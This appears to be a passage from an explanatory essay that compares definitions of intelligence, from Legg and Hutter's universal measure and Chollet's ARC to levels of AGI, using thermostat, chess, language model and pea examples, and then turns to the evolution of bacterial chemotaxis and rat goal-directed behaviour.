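Deep Blue ranks below the table learner. Specifying chess would take a program much longer than 100 bits, but even at 100 bits, the weight of chess would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or less than one part in 10³⁰, so playing perfectly would add almost nothing to Deep Blue's score. The table learner does better in very simple environments, each of which may count for more than a thousandth of the total. Legg and Hutter note that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

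A human's score is harder to estimate. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, so people might not do especially well in arbitrary environments compared with some learning programs.

### A thermostat in three environments

To see how the formula scores a thermostat, suppose an agent observes "cold" or "warm" with equal probability at each step, and can turn a heater on or leave it off. Unlike in a real house, the agent's actions do not affect the next observation. The thermostat always heats when it is cold and never when it is warm.

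Suppose also that there are only three environments. The first rewards the agent for acting like a normal thermostat, heating when it is cold and not when it is warm. The second rewards the reverse. The third rewards the agent whenever it does something different from what it did on the previous step. Each spreads a total reward of 1 evenly over a very large number of steps.

The complexities in the table are assumed for the example, and the calculation leaves out any reward an agent loses while learning.

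| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Thermostat's reward | Random agent's reward | Table learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Reverse | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Alternating | 4 | 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Score** | | | **0.156** | **0.156** | **0.269** |

The thermostat scores 1 in the normal environment and 0 in the reverse one. In the alternating environment it is right half the time, because the weather is equally likely to change or stay the same between steps. Its total score is therefore 1/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 0 + 1/16 × 0.5, or about 0.156. The random agent is right half the time in every environment and gets exactly the same total.

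In both the normal and the reverse environments, the table learner finds out which action earns reward in each kind of weather. It then takes that action 90 per cent of the time and acts at random otherwise. Half of the random actions are also right, so it earns 0.95. It cannot learn to alternate, so in this example it earns 0.5 in the environment that rewards alternating. An agent that also remembered its last action could earn 0.95 in all three environments and would score 0.297.

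The thermostat is slightly better than the table learner at regulating temperature, because it never tries out other actions. It scores lower overall because it behaves the same way when the rewards are reversed. It would fail for the same reason with Kenton and colleagues' altered heater, which cools the room instead of warming it.

Ignoring the reward lost during learning favours the table learner. In Legg and Hutter's alternating environment, the reward available halves at each step, so less than a thousandth of the total is left after ten steps. A learner that needed ten steps to discover the pattern would gain almost nothing from it. When rewards come that early, a system that starts with the right rule has a large advantage over one that has to learn it.

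### What happens on another machine?

The complexities in the example depend on the reference machine. On another machine, a one-bit program might specify the normal environment, while each of the others needs six bits. The weights would then be 1/2, 1/64 and 1/64. The agents would behave exactly as before, but their scores would change.

| Agent | Score with complexities of 3, 3 and 4 | Score with complexities of 1, 6 and 6 |
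|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 0.156 | 0.266 |
| Thermostat | 0.156 | 0.508 |
| Table learner | 0.269 | 0.498 |
| Learner that remembers its last action | 0.297 | 0.505 |

The thermostat now comes first, because the one environment that suits it counts for far more than the other two together.

A theorem limits how much complexities can change when they are measured with a different universal computer. The new computer can run programs written for the old one if it first has an interpreter, a program that translates between them, so the switch adds at most the interpreter's length to the complexity of anything. Legg and Hutter say that this constant is small for reasonable machines. But in the example, changes of at most three bits were enough to reverse the ranking. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) notes that the constant is as large as the interpreter. If the interpreter took 1,000 bits,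 the weight of an environment could change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that any policy a computer could follow, including a thermostat's or even doing nothing, can score as close to the maximum as we like on a suitably chosen reference machine. They imagine an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy, but gives no reward once the agent departs from it. They then construct a reference machine that gives this environment a very large weight.

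The same method can give AIXI a very low score. The version of AIXI that is best on one reference machine starts with a particular action. An environment could give no reward forever after that action and the maximum reward after any other. If a second machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight, that AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective and that AIXI is best only relative to a reference machine.

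### Can we exclude the bad machines?

One reply is that these machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine can change the ranking. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple, and thought natural choices of machine would not much change the order of their simple agents either.

It is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that the machine and some standard machine can each run the other's programs with only a short interpreter. But then we have to choose the standard machine, which raises the same problem. The requirement also might not exclude a machine biased towards thermostats. By their calculation, a machine with a margin of 0.001 needs only about ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The extra bits needed in the other direction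 include the length of the favoured policy, and a thermostat's policy is very short.

Markus Müller tried to find natural machines by considering how easily each one simulates the others, but Leike and Hutter report that the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist. The search continues, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) argues that a class of machines with desirable properties for prediction could not allow arbitrary weights.

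Another option is to choose a reference machine that resembles the world we care about. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, suggest that a complex reference machine could simulate reality, so that each challenge would have roughly the weight it has in real life. *Artificiality's First Exam* explains how a large language model could serve as a reference machine. Either choice would make the score more relevant to practical life, but it would sacrifice some of the independence from any particular world or culture that was part of the original aim.

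Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that the score's dependence on the choice of machine could be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence. For example, with a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs, the formula would measure chess intelligence. That is a reasonable use of the formula, but a high score would then not be evidence of general intelligence.

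### Testing agents with random programs

Nobody can calculate the exact score, even after choosing a machine. To find an environment's complexity, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those programs run for a very long time and others never stop, and no general method can tell which is which. Legg and Hutter accept this because they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare it to the definition of a random sequence as one with no pattern. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, but we can check for many.

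Legg and Veness turned the definition into a practical test. They used BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and added an instruction that produces a random symbol. They generated programs at random and used each one as an environment for the agent. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of being generated, so the sampling gives simpler environments more weight, as the definition requires, without anyone having to calculate their complexity. They discarded programs that took too long to respond.

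One bit of each program determined whether to reverse the sign of the rewards, so an agent that acted at random would score zero on average.

They tested six agents, using 10,000 samples for most of them. When each agent had 100,000 steps in every environment, the agents ranked as expected. From worst to best, they were a random agent, one that tracked the average reward for each action, three versions of a standard learning method, and an approximation of AIXI. With fewer steps, the approximation of AIXI did relatively worse because it learned slowly, while the other agents stayed in the same order. This supports the worry that a more powerful agent may do worse when it has little time to learn.

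The order of the six agents hardly changed when Legg and Veness altered details of the machine, such as the number of symbols it could store in each cell. This is some evidence that ordinary machines give sensible results. But every variation was of one language, BF, which Legg and Veness acknowledge is a single data point, and the experiment came before Leike and Hutter's proof. It shows only that BF was not a bad machine for these six agents.

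### What the measure says about simple goal pursuit

A thermostat would also score zero on average in Legg and Veness's test. It responds only to temperature, so reversing the rewards doesn't change what it does, and its scores in the two versions of an environment cancel out.

Alexander and Hutter prove more generally that any agent that ignores rewards has an intelligence of exactly zero, if rewards can be negative and the reference machine gives each environment the same complexity as the version with its rewards reversed. Thermostats therefore score zero, and so does Deep Blue if its moves depend only on the position on the board, since it would win at chess even when losing was rewarded.

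Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, suggest that this kind of symmetry may be a desirable property of reference machines. It is attractive because it does not favour one set point over another. But symmetry is optional, and reference machines that favour heating cold rooms still give the thermostat a high score.

The second-lowest agent in Legg and Veness's test ignored its observations completely, but it tracked which actions brought more reward and scored above zero. A thermostat reacts to its surroundings and corrects for disturbances, which that agent cannot do, yet the thermostat gets no credit because it cannot change its goal.

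The thermostat may still have a goal. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a working thermostat the maximum score for keeping a room comfortable, because the measure takes that goal as given. Legg and Hutter's measure scores an agent on how well it pursues whatever goals its environments reward. Together, the two results show that a system can pursue one goal perfectly without having any general intelligence.

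The measure also gives limited support to the claim that general intelligence presupposes goals. The formula needs a standard of success to produce a score, but that standard comes from the environment. The agent doesn't need to have had a goal of its own before the test, or to represent one internally. Legg and Hutter say that a huge table of answers would count as intelligent if it performed well enough.

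The formula also doesn't imply that simple goal pursuit must develop into general intelligence, since it compares finished agents regardless of how they came about. It does suggest what a thermostat would need to begin moving towards it. If the thermostat could try different dial settings and keep the one that brought the most reward, it would have a very limited general ability, because someone could give it a new goal by changing the reward.

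## Where do other definitions draw the line between narrow and general intelligence?

A thermostat that learned to adjust its own dial would have a little of the general ability that Legg and Hutter measure. Other researchers define intelligence differently, and some would not call even this thermostat intelligent. Their disagreements are easier to follow if we separate the question of which systems count as intelligent from the question of how many tasks an intelligent system can do, which people often confuse.

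### Which systems count, and how much can each one do?

A broad concept of intelligence covers many kinds of system, whereas "general" and "narrow" describe how many kinds of task a single system can do. *A Theory of Intelligences* (Hochberg, 2024, preprint) uses one of the broadest concepts. It treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and applies the idea to physical systems as well as to living things and AI. A concept that broad could include a thermostat, but the thermostat's intelligence would still be extremely narrow.

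The debate about plants is mostly about how to define intelligence. Trewavas counts all life as intelligent, while opponents summarised by Khattar and colleagues object that plants have no nerves and make no conscious decisions. Neither side bases its case on how many tasks a pea can do, so showing that it can do more would not answer the objection about nerves.

Few people deny that a language model can write a poem, translate it and explain a tax form. The debate is mostly about whether it can do enough, and do it well enough, to be general. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, thinks the models' reasoning keeps getting more general but that they still can't learn from experience. According to the same article, Yann LeCun, a Turing Prize winner and formerly Meta's chief AI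 scientist, makes the more basic objection that current AI isn't intelligent.

No experiment can settle how broad the concept of intelligence should be, but some choices are worse than others. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang argues that a definition must count ordinary people as intelligent, or it is about something else. He adds that it must not depend on features only humans have, because that would rule out other kinds of intelligence from the start. He also warns that making the concept as broad as possible would make it trivial, which is the problem with saying that life itself is intelligent.

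The AI researcher François Chollet describes the opposite mistake in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He points out that companies and markets fit many accepted definitions of intelligence, since they achieve goals in varied conditions and adapt when those conditions change. He thinks we refuse to call them intelligent only because they aren't enough like us.

### What do different test scores have in common?

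Psychologists gave "general intelligence" a technical meaning long before anyone built an AI system. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people's results on seemingly unrelated tests were correlated. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at number puzzles. Spearman proposed that a single factor, *g*, contributes to performance on all the tests. If *g* is the only reason two tests are correlated, the correlation between them equals the product of their correlations with *g*. Tests that correlate with *g* at 0.8 and 0.7 should then correlate with each other at 0.56.

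One psychologist's definition, quoted in *AI Evaluation* (2014), describes general intelligence as a very broad trait covering the speed and quality of a person's responses to all cognitive tasks. The definition does not mention goals, and whoever writes the test decides what counts as a good answer.

Spearman found *g* by comparing people with one another, so *g* doesn't measure how wide the range of human abilities is. Chollet makes this point with physical fitness. If we tested many people at running, swimming and throwing, we would expect their results to correlate, and we could calculate a general factor of fitness. That wouldn't mean a very fit person could cope with the surface of Venus.

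A test that works for comparing people may also be useless for machines. McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, notes that a child's ability to repeat a string of digits correlates well with other mental abilities, but that even a very limited computer can repeat digits easily. A single thermostat has no *g*, because there is no group of test-takers to compare it with. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without referring to the psychologists' definition.

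### The computational part of achieving goals

McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Two people carrying a piano upstairs, for example, use intelligence to work out how to turn it on the landing. Their strength also helps them reach the goal, but it is not part of their intelligence because it is not computation.

McCarthy drew no sharp line between intelligent and unintelligent systems. He thought intelligence occurs in varying kinds and degrees in people, many animals and some machines, and that it consists of many mechanisms, of which computers have only some. Chess programs, for example, play at grandmaster level mostly by examining huge numbers of positions. They consider each position as a whole, while human players also divide it into separate struggles, analyse each and then consider how they interact. McCarthy was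 willing to call programs that rely on a few well-understood mechanisms "somewhat intelligent". On his view, a system becomes more general by gaining mechanisms rather than by improving at a task it already does.

Goals are central to this definition, but it does not specify which systems have them. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the reinforcement-learning textbook, tried to settle this using Dennett's idea that having a goal depends partly on the observer. Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, summarises the argument with a thermostat. A house's residents understand the thermostat best as trying to keep a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts. For Sutton, a system is goal-seeking if it is more useful to understand it in terms of its outcomes than its mechanisms.

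If we combine the two accounts, the thermostat has a trace of intelligence for the tenant and none for the technician. A machine could then lose its intelligence without changing, because people learned how it works. Something like this has happened in AI. Chollet cites Pamela McCorduck's observation that whenever someone got a computer to play good draughts or solve a simple problem, critics said this wasn't thinking. It is hard to accept a definition that makes the critics right merely because they know how the program works.

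Wang avoids the problem by leaving goals out of his definition of intelligence, which is "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". On this definition, an intelligent system has too little information or time to find the best answer, so it does what it can and adjusts based on experience. A thermostat has little knowledge, but it doesn't adapt, because nothing that happens to it changes its rule. Wang also notes that people don't usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by checking every possibility, even when this works perfectly.

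The definition still involves goals indirectly, because adapting means changing for the better and something has to determine what is better. But it does not require the system to represent a goal or to have had one before it began to adapt. Wang reports that many researchers believe general-purpose systems differ in kind from special-purpose ones. If they are right, putting a chess program, a thermostat and a thousand other narrow devices together would not produce a general intelligence.

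### How efficiently does a system learn?

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A person who plays chess well has shown intelligence, because they must have learned the game using abilities that would also work for other tasks. Deep Blue's skill is not evidence of intelligence, because its programmers supplied it. Chollet likens a program that only records an engineer's solution to the ink and paper of a written proof.

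Unlimited practice can also produce skill without much intelligence. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found within days ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet's measure therefore takes account of four things besides skill:

- The scope is the set of tasks we have decided to care about. A system is intelligent only relative to a scope.
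- Priors are what the system knows about a task before it starts.
- Experience is the relevant new information it takes in while practising.
- Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution a system still has to work out, given what it started with and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in practice.

For each task, the main part of the formula is

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

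The full measure multiplies this by the value we place on the task, accounts for the different courses of practice a system might go through, and averages the result over the tasks in scope. Chollet measures priors, experience and generalisation difficulty as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task.

Suppose the task is to run the heating in an unfamiliar house, and the shortest adequate program takes 100 bits. A quick learner starts with 20 of those bits and picks up 30 from practice. A slow learner starts with the same 20 but needs 80 bits of experience, because it has to see the same facts several times. The third system is a thermostat already designed for this house. All three end up equally skilled, so we can set skill at 1 for each.

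| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ready-made thermostat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The thermostat keeps the house as comfortable as the other two, but it scores zero because it never had to handle a situation its designer hadn't already handled.

Chollet also gives less credit than Legg and Hutter do for finding the simplest explanation of the past, because preparing for an uncertain future can require keeping information that was of no use before. In his example, a learner has to label points on a line "true" or "false". The point at −0.75 is false and the point at 0.15 is true, so a very short rule, "true if above zero", fits both. The next point, at −0.1, is true, so the rule gets it wrong. A longer program that remembers the old points and copies the label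 of the nearest one gets it right.

For Chollet, generality is a matter of degree. He gives four grades:

1. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possibility does not generalise, because nothing it meets can be new.
2. An image classifier that recognises cats in photographs it hasn't seen generalises locally, to new examples of a familiar task.
3. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would generalise broadly, across a whole family of related tasks.
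4. Humans generalise to tasks that have only an abstract resemblance to anything they have met before. Chollet reserves "general intelligence" for this.

A thermostat belongs with the noughts-and-crosses program, since its rule already covers every temperature it could register.

Chollet's measure needs a standard of success, which each task's scoring rule provides. The system generates programs that score well, but Chollet says he does not try to model why it should pursue that goal. Like Legg and Hutter's measure, his therefore assumes goals without assuming that they are the system's own.

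### Where do the ARC tests stand?

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly, so he also designed a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or to slide one shape until it touches another. The test-taker then gets a new grid and has three attempts to produce the matching grid exactly.

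Chollet made every puzzle different and kept 200 of them private, so that neither a program nor its developers could prepare for them. The only knowledge they require is what he thinks people are born knowing about objects, numbers, shapes and goals. It may help test-takers to see one shape as "chasing" another, but they don't need to have any particular goals themselves.

The best AI systems failed the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, for several years. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that by September 2026 reasoning models had nearly saturated it, and that their progress had led to two successors, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3.

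Scores that high are hard to reconcile with the view that language models only repeat what they have seen. They are weaker evidence about efficiency, because a score does not measure how much built-in knowledge and practice went into it. *PotARCin* also questions whether a model that solves a puzzle has learned its rule well enough to reuse it in closely related puzzles.

### Measuring machines against people

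Other researchers compare AI systems directly with humans. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) traces this approach to the "Levels of AGI" that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with something like human breadth. Morris and colleagues treat performance and generality as separate dimensions. Performance is the "depth" of a system's abilities compared with people's, and generality is the "breadth" of those abilities (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025).

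The scale begins at Level 0, "no AI", followed by Level 1, "emerging". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds for the higher levels. A "competent" general system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "expert" system matches the 90th, and a "virtuoso" system matches the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo performs at the virtuoso level, but it is a narrow system. General systems from around 2024 reached only "emerging AGI".

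This removes the confusion in popular accounts that call AI narrow until it is as good as humans and general afterwards. But Morris and colleagues still sort systems into two classes of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection to this from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who propose five levels of generality based on the range of tasks a system has mastered. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) puts a "broad" class between narrow and general.

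Dividing AI into narrow and general is awkward for language models because their abilities are uneven. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Morris and colleagues regarded current systems as competent narrow AI, not as AGI of any level. A model that is competent at some tasks and much weaker at most others could fit either category.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Because an AI's abilities can be uneven, they score ten broad abilities separately, each worth 10 per cent. The ten come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of human test results.

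| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

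GPT-5 knew far more history than most people, but it couldn't remember a conversation from the day before. A total score can hide such a gap. A system that couldn't store new memories but got full marks for everything else would score 90 per cent, although a person who couldn't store new memories would need constant care. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) therefore stresses that a system must reach parity across the whole profile, and that the systems tested in 2025 do not. It also distinguishes the psychological theory, which nobody devised with AI in mind, from the later decisions about how to adapt and weight the tests.

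Chollet would weight these abilities very differently. He thinks a test of general intelligence should leave out abilities that people acquire through experience, such as reading and writing, because a system that learns efficiently will pick them up anyway. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics supply 29 of GPT-5's 57 points.

Goals hardly appear in the list. One of the narrower abilities under on-the-spot reasoning is planning a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal, such as visiting three cities in 14 days with a limited choice of flights. It is worth 1 per cent of the total, and GPT-5 got full marks for it. The tester sets the goal, so Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of general intelligence requires a system to be able to work towards a goal that someone gives it, but not to have one of its own.

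### Is human intelligence general?

All these comparisons use people as the example of general intelligence. In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. For example, he said we "suck" at chess because we don't have the memory to search through enough possible moves. He added that we can't notice our own limits because we only consider problems we can imagine, according to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025).

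Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that can run any program, and so could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought that people's invention of chess, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, was more remarkable than their imperfect play. LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about words, as Webull reported, and that a brain that could compute anything in theory is still hopelessly inefficient at most problems.

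Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors developed his side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, isn't objectively good at chess, because an ordinary computer can easily beat him. They add that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, because their time, memory and attention are finite.

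Chollet's evidence supports the view that human intelligence is specialised. People are remarkably good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a program that always goes to the farthest point. The two problems are very similar, but only finding short routes resembles something our ancestors needed to do.

The chess example is less convincing, because it is about how well people play, not how many things they can learn. Carlsen loses to the program, but he can drive a car and follow a recipe. The argument from all possible problems is too broad, because it would deny generality to every finite system, and we would then need another word for the difference between a human and a beaver. Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that all learning methods do equally well when averaged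 over every possible problem with equal weight. But as Chollet points out, the tasks we could meet in our universe are not spread evenly over all possible problems, so the theorem does not rule out a system that is good at all those tasks.

Hassabis's argument has a gap too. The brain would be general in his sense only if it could learn any skill, and being approximately a Turing machine doesn't guarantee that. A laptop is also approximately a Turing machine, but somebody has to write the programs it runs.

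Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at any important human task and could also do useful things that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. This is close to Chollet's definition, although they reject his as inconsistent because he calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense". That objection seems too strict, since something can be general without covering everything.

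### Five systems under eight definitions

In this table, an asterisk marks a verdict inferred from the definition. The other verdicts come from the definitions' authors or from accounts of their work.

| Definition | Thermostat | Pea plant | Chess program | Language model | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive variation in a living thing (Trewavas) | No* | Yes | No* | No* | Yes |
| Shared factor in test scores (Spearman) | Does not apply* | Does not apply* | Does not apply* | Only across a group of models* | Yes, in varying amounts |
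| Computational part of achieving goals (McCarthy) | A trace at most* | A trace at most* | Somewhat intelligent | Intelligent in some ways* | Yes |
| Adaptation with too little knowledge and resources (Wang) | No* | Only if it learns* | No* | Partly* | Yes |
| Efficiency in acquiring skills (Chollet) | None* | None unless it learns* | None | Some* | General in a limited sense |
| Depth and breadth compared with people (Morris and colleagues) | Level 0, no AI* | Outside the scale* | Narrow, virtuoso or superhuman* | Emerging AGI (systems of 2024) | The standard of comparison |
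| Abilities of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 0%* | 0%* | About 0%* | 57% (GPT-5, 2025) | 100% if well educated |
| Learning to exceed people at anything important (Goldfeder and colleagues) | No* | No* | No* | Not yet* | Specialised, not general |

The chess program here is one like Deep Blue, whose skill is built in. The language model gets "partly" under Wang's definition because it can adjust to what a user tells it during a conversation but usually keeps nothing afterwards.

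The pea is the only system whose classification depends on an experiment about what it can do at all. If a larger repeat of Gagliano and colleagues' work showed that peas can learn to follow a fan, a pea would score slightly above zero on Chollet's measure and would meet Wang's definition to a small degree. The result would not change Trewavas's view, since he already counts the pea as intelligent, or the pea's score on a list of abilities that begins with general knowledge and reading.

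## Which came first in the history of life?

Peas, rats and people are all alive today, so ranking them by ability does not show which ability is oldest. Behaviour rarely leaves fossils, so biologists mostly infer its history from living species. If two species inherited a trait from a common ancestor, the trait is at least as old as that ancestor. But if each species evolved the trait separately, or one acquired the genes for it from the other, the trait may be younger than their common ancestor.

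Chemotaxis, in which a cell moves towards some chemicals and away from others, is the best-studied ancient candidate for goal-directed behaviour under the broad definition.

### How a bacterium finds food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and swims by rotating thin filaments called flagella. At swimming speed, a bacterium is too small to detect a difference in chemical concentration between its two ends, as *Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil* explains, so it compares the current concentration with the concentration a few seconds ago.

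1. The bacterium swims fairly straight for about a second, which biologists call a run. It then tumbles for about a tenth of a second and sets off in a new, random direction.
2. Receptors on its surface bind to an attractant, such as a nutrient. This makes an enzyme called CheA less active. CheA attaches phosphate to a protein, CheY, which then makes the flagellar motors switch direction and the cell tumble. More attractant therefore means fewer tumbles and longer runs.
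3. Another enzyme, CheR, attaches small chemical tags called methyl groups to the inactive receptors, which makes them more active again. A fourth protein, CheB, removes the tags from active receptors. These changes lag behind the concentration, so the number of tags works as a memory of the last few seconds.
4. If the concentration keeps rising, the tags do not catch up and the run continues. If it levels off, they do, and tumbling returns to its usual rate. If it falls, the receptors have too many tags for the new concentration, CheA becomes more active, and the bacterium tumbles sooner.

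The timings come from *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, and *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes how the two tagging enzymes work against each other.

A small difference in how long runs last is enough to move a bacterium towards food. Suppose, to simplify, that it swims only directly towards the food or directly away from it, at 20 micrometres a second. Runs towards the food last 1.2 seconds and runs away from it last 1 second. After one run of each kind, the bacterium is 4 micrometres closer, or about two body lengths. This takes 2.4 seconds, including two tumbles, so in a minute the bacterium would advance about 100 micrometres without choosing a direction.

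The tagging in step 3 is negative feedback that keeps the activity of the receptors steady, not the supply of food. *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* notes that this feedback makes the bacterium respond to changes in concentration rather than the absolute level. It can therefore keep moving towards higher concentrations even where food is already plentiful. If a current carries the bacterium away, the same mechanism brings it back, so its behaviour is goal-directed on the broad definition. The bacterium does this without predicting anything, and so resembles the textbook example of an automated taxi that remembers the previous video frame but still brakes by rule.

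### How old is this kind of steering?

The evidence is stronger for swimming than for steering. Philip, Grewal and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the loss of flagellar motility across the tree of life*, searched 11,365 bacterial genomes for 54 proteins involved in flagella, then worked out where on the bacterial family tree swimming evolved and was lost. Lineages lost it about four times as readily as they gained it, and the last common ancestor of all living bacteria probably had it. Coleman, Davín and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion about this ancestor from the histories of 11,272 gene families, allowing for genes that had jumped between species.

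That ancestor's flagellum may have been complex. Earlier comparisons found only 24 flagellar genes conserved across bacteria, but a 2026 preprint by Selcuk, Andrianova and colleagues, *The last bacterial common ancestor encoded a complex flagellum*, adds 28 more.

A cell with a flagellum could swim at random, so the flagellum does not prove that the cell could steer. Wuichet and Zhulin (2010), in *Origins and diversification of a complex signal transduction system in prokaryotes*, found the chemotaxis system in most species of prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea, whose cells lack a nucleus). They concluded that it evolved from simpler systems that switch genes on and off in response to a signal.

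Archaea seem to have acquired their chemotaxis system from bacteria. According to Briegel, Ortega and colleagues (2015), in *Structural conservation of chemotaxis machinery across Archaea and Bacteria*, the last common ancestor of the archaea lacked the system, and archaea gained it later by gene transfer. Mahanta, Baker and Sharma (2026), in *Phylogenomic coupling of F1 chemosensory and archaellum systems*, describe the likely donor as the last common ancestor of bacteria, which would mean that this ancestor could already steer. That is plausible for a swimmer, but it is less certain that the ancestor could steer than that it had a flagellum.

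*E. coli* did not inherit its present steering system directly from that time. In *Repurposing a chemosensory macromolecular machine*, Ortega, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that its ancestors had two chemosensory systems, and that one took over the other's function before the other disappeared. Steering can therefore be older than the proteins that now carry it out.

The dates are uncertain too, because bacteria leave few recognisable fossils. Wang and Luo (2025), in *Dating the Bacterial Tree of Life Based on Ancient Symbiosis*, dated bacteria using the better fossil record of complex organisms. Some bacteria live only inside particular hosts, and a group that has lived this way since it originated cannot be older than its host. Using many such constraints, they estimated that the last common ancestor of bacteria lived between 4.0 and 3.5 billion years ago. The oldest widely accepted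 animal fossils are less than 600 million years old, so bacterial swimming would be far older than any animal even if the estimate were wrong by a billion years.

Some kind of sensing may go back further. *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution* (Westall, 2025) reports that molecular clocks, which estimate dates from accumulated genetic differences, place the last common ancestor of all life at 4.33 to 4.09 billion years ago. According to *The Landscape of the Emergence of Life*, the biologist Galperin looked for signalling proteins that this organism had, and could confidently trace only one family of enzymes and their counterparts back to it. Those enzymes pass on signals inside a cell, but their presence doesn't show whether the organism moved.

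### What does a rat know about a lever?

Animal psychologists use "goal-directed" for something much rarer than chemotaxis. Okasha contrasts an insect flying towards a light with a rat finding its way out of a maze. Ernst Mayr and Ernest Nagel would have called both goal-directed, but animal psychologists treat the insect as the standard example of behaviour that isn't goal-directed, because it follows a hardwired instinct.

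The psychologist Anthony Dickinson made this distinction testable by setting two conditions for goal-directed action. The action must depend on the animal's knowledge that the action brings about the outcome, and on whether the animal currently wants that outcome.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, made a food unpleasant to rats after they had learned to work for it. Hungry rats received two kinds of pellet, one by pressing a lever and the other regardless of what they did. The experimenters then removed the lever and injected the rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after the rats had eaten one of the foods. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for the others it was the free food. Finally, the experimenters returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced pellets.

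Both groups had been ill, so illness alone could not explain a difference between them. Withholding the pellets also mattered, because a rat that pressed the lever and received a pellet it now disliked could have learned from that to stop pressing. The rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed less than the others, even though pressing had never brought them a pellet they disliked. They must have combined two things learned at different times: that pressing produced this food, and that this food was now unpleasant.

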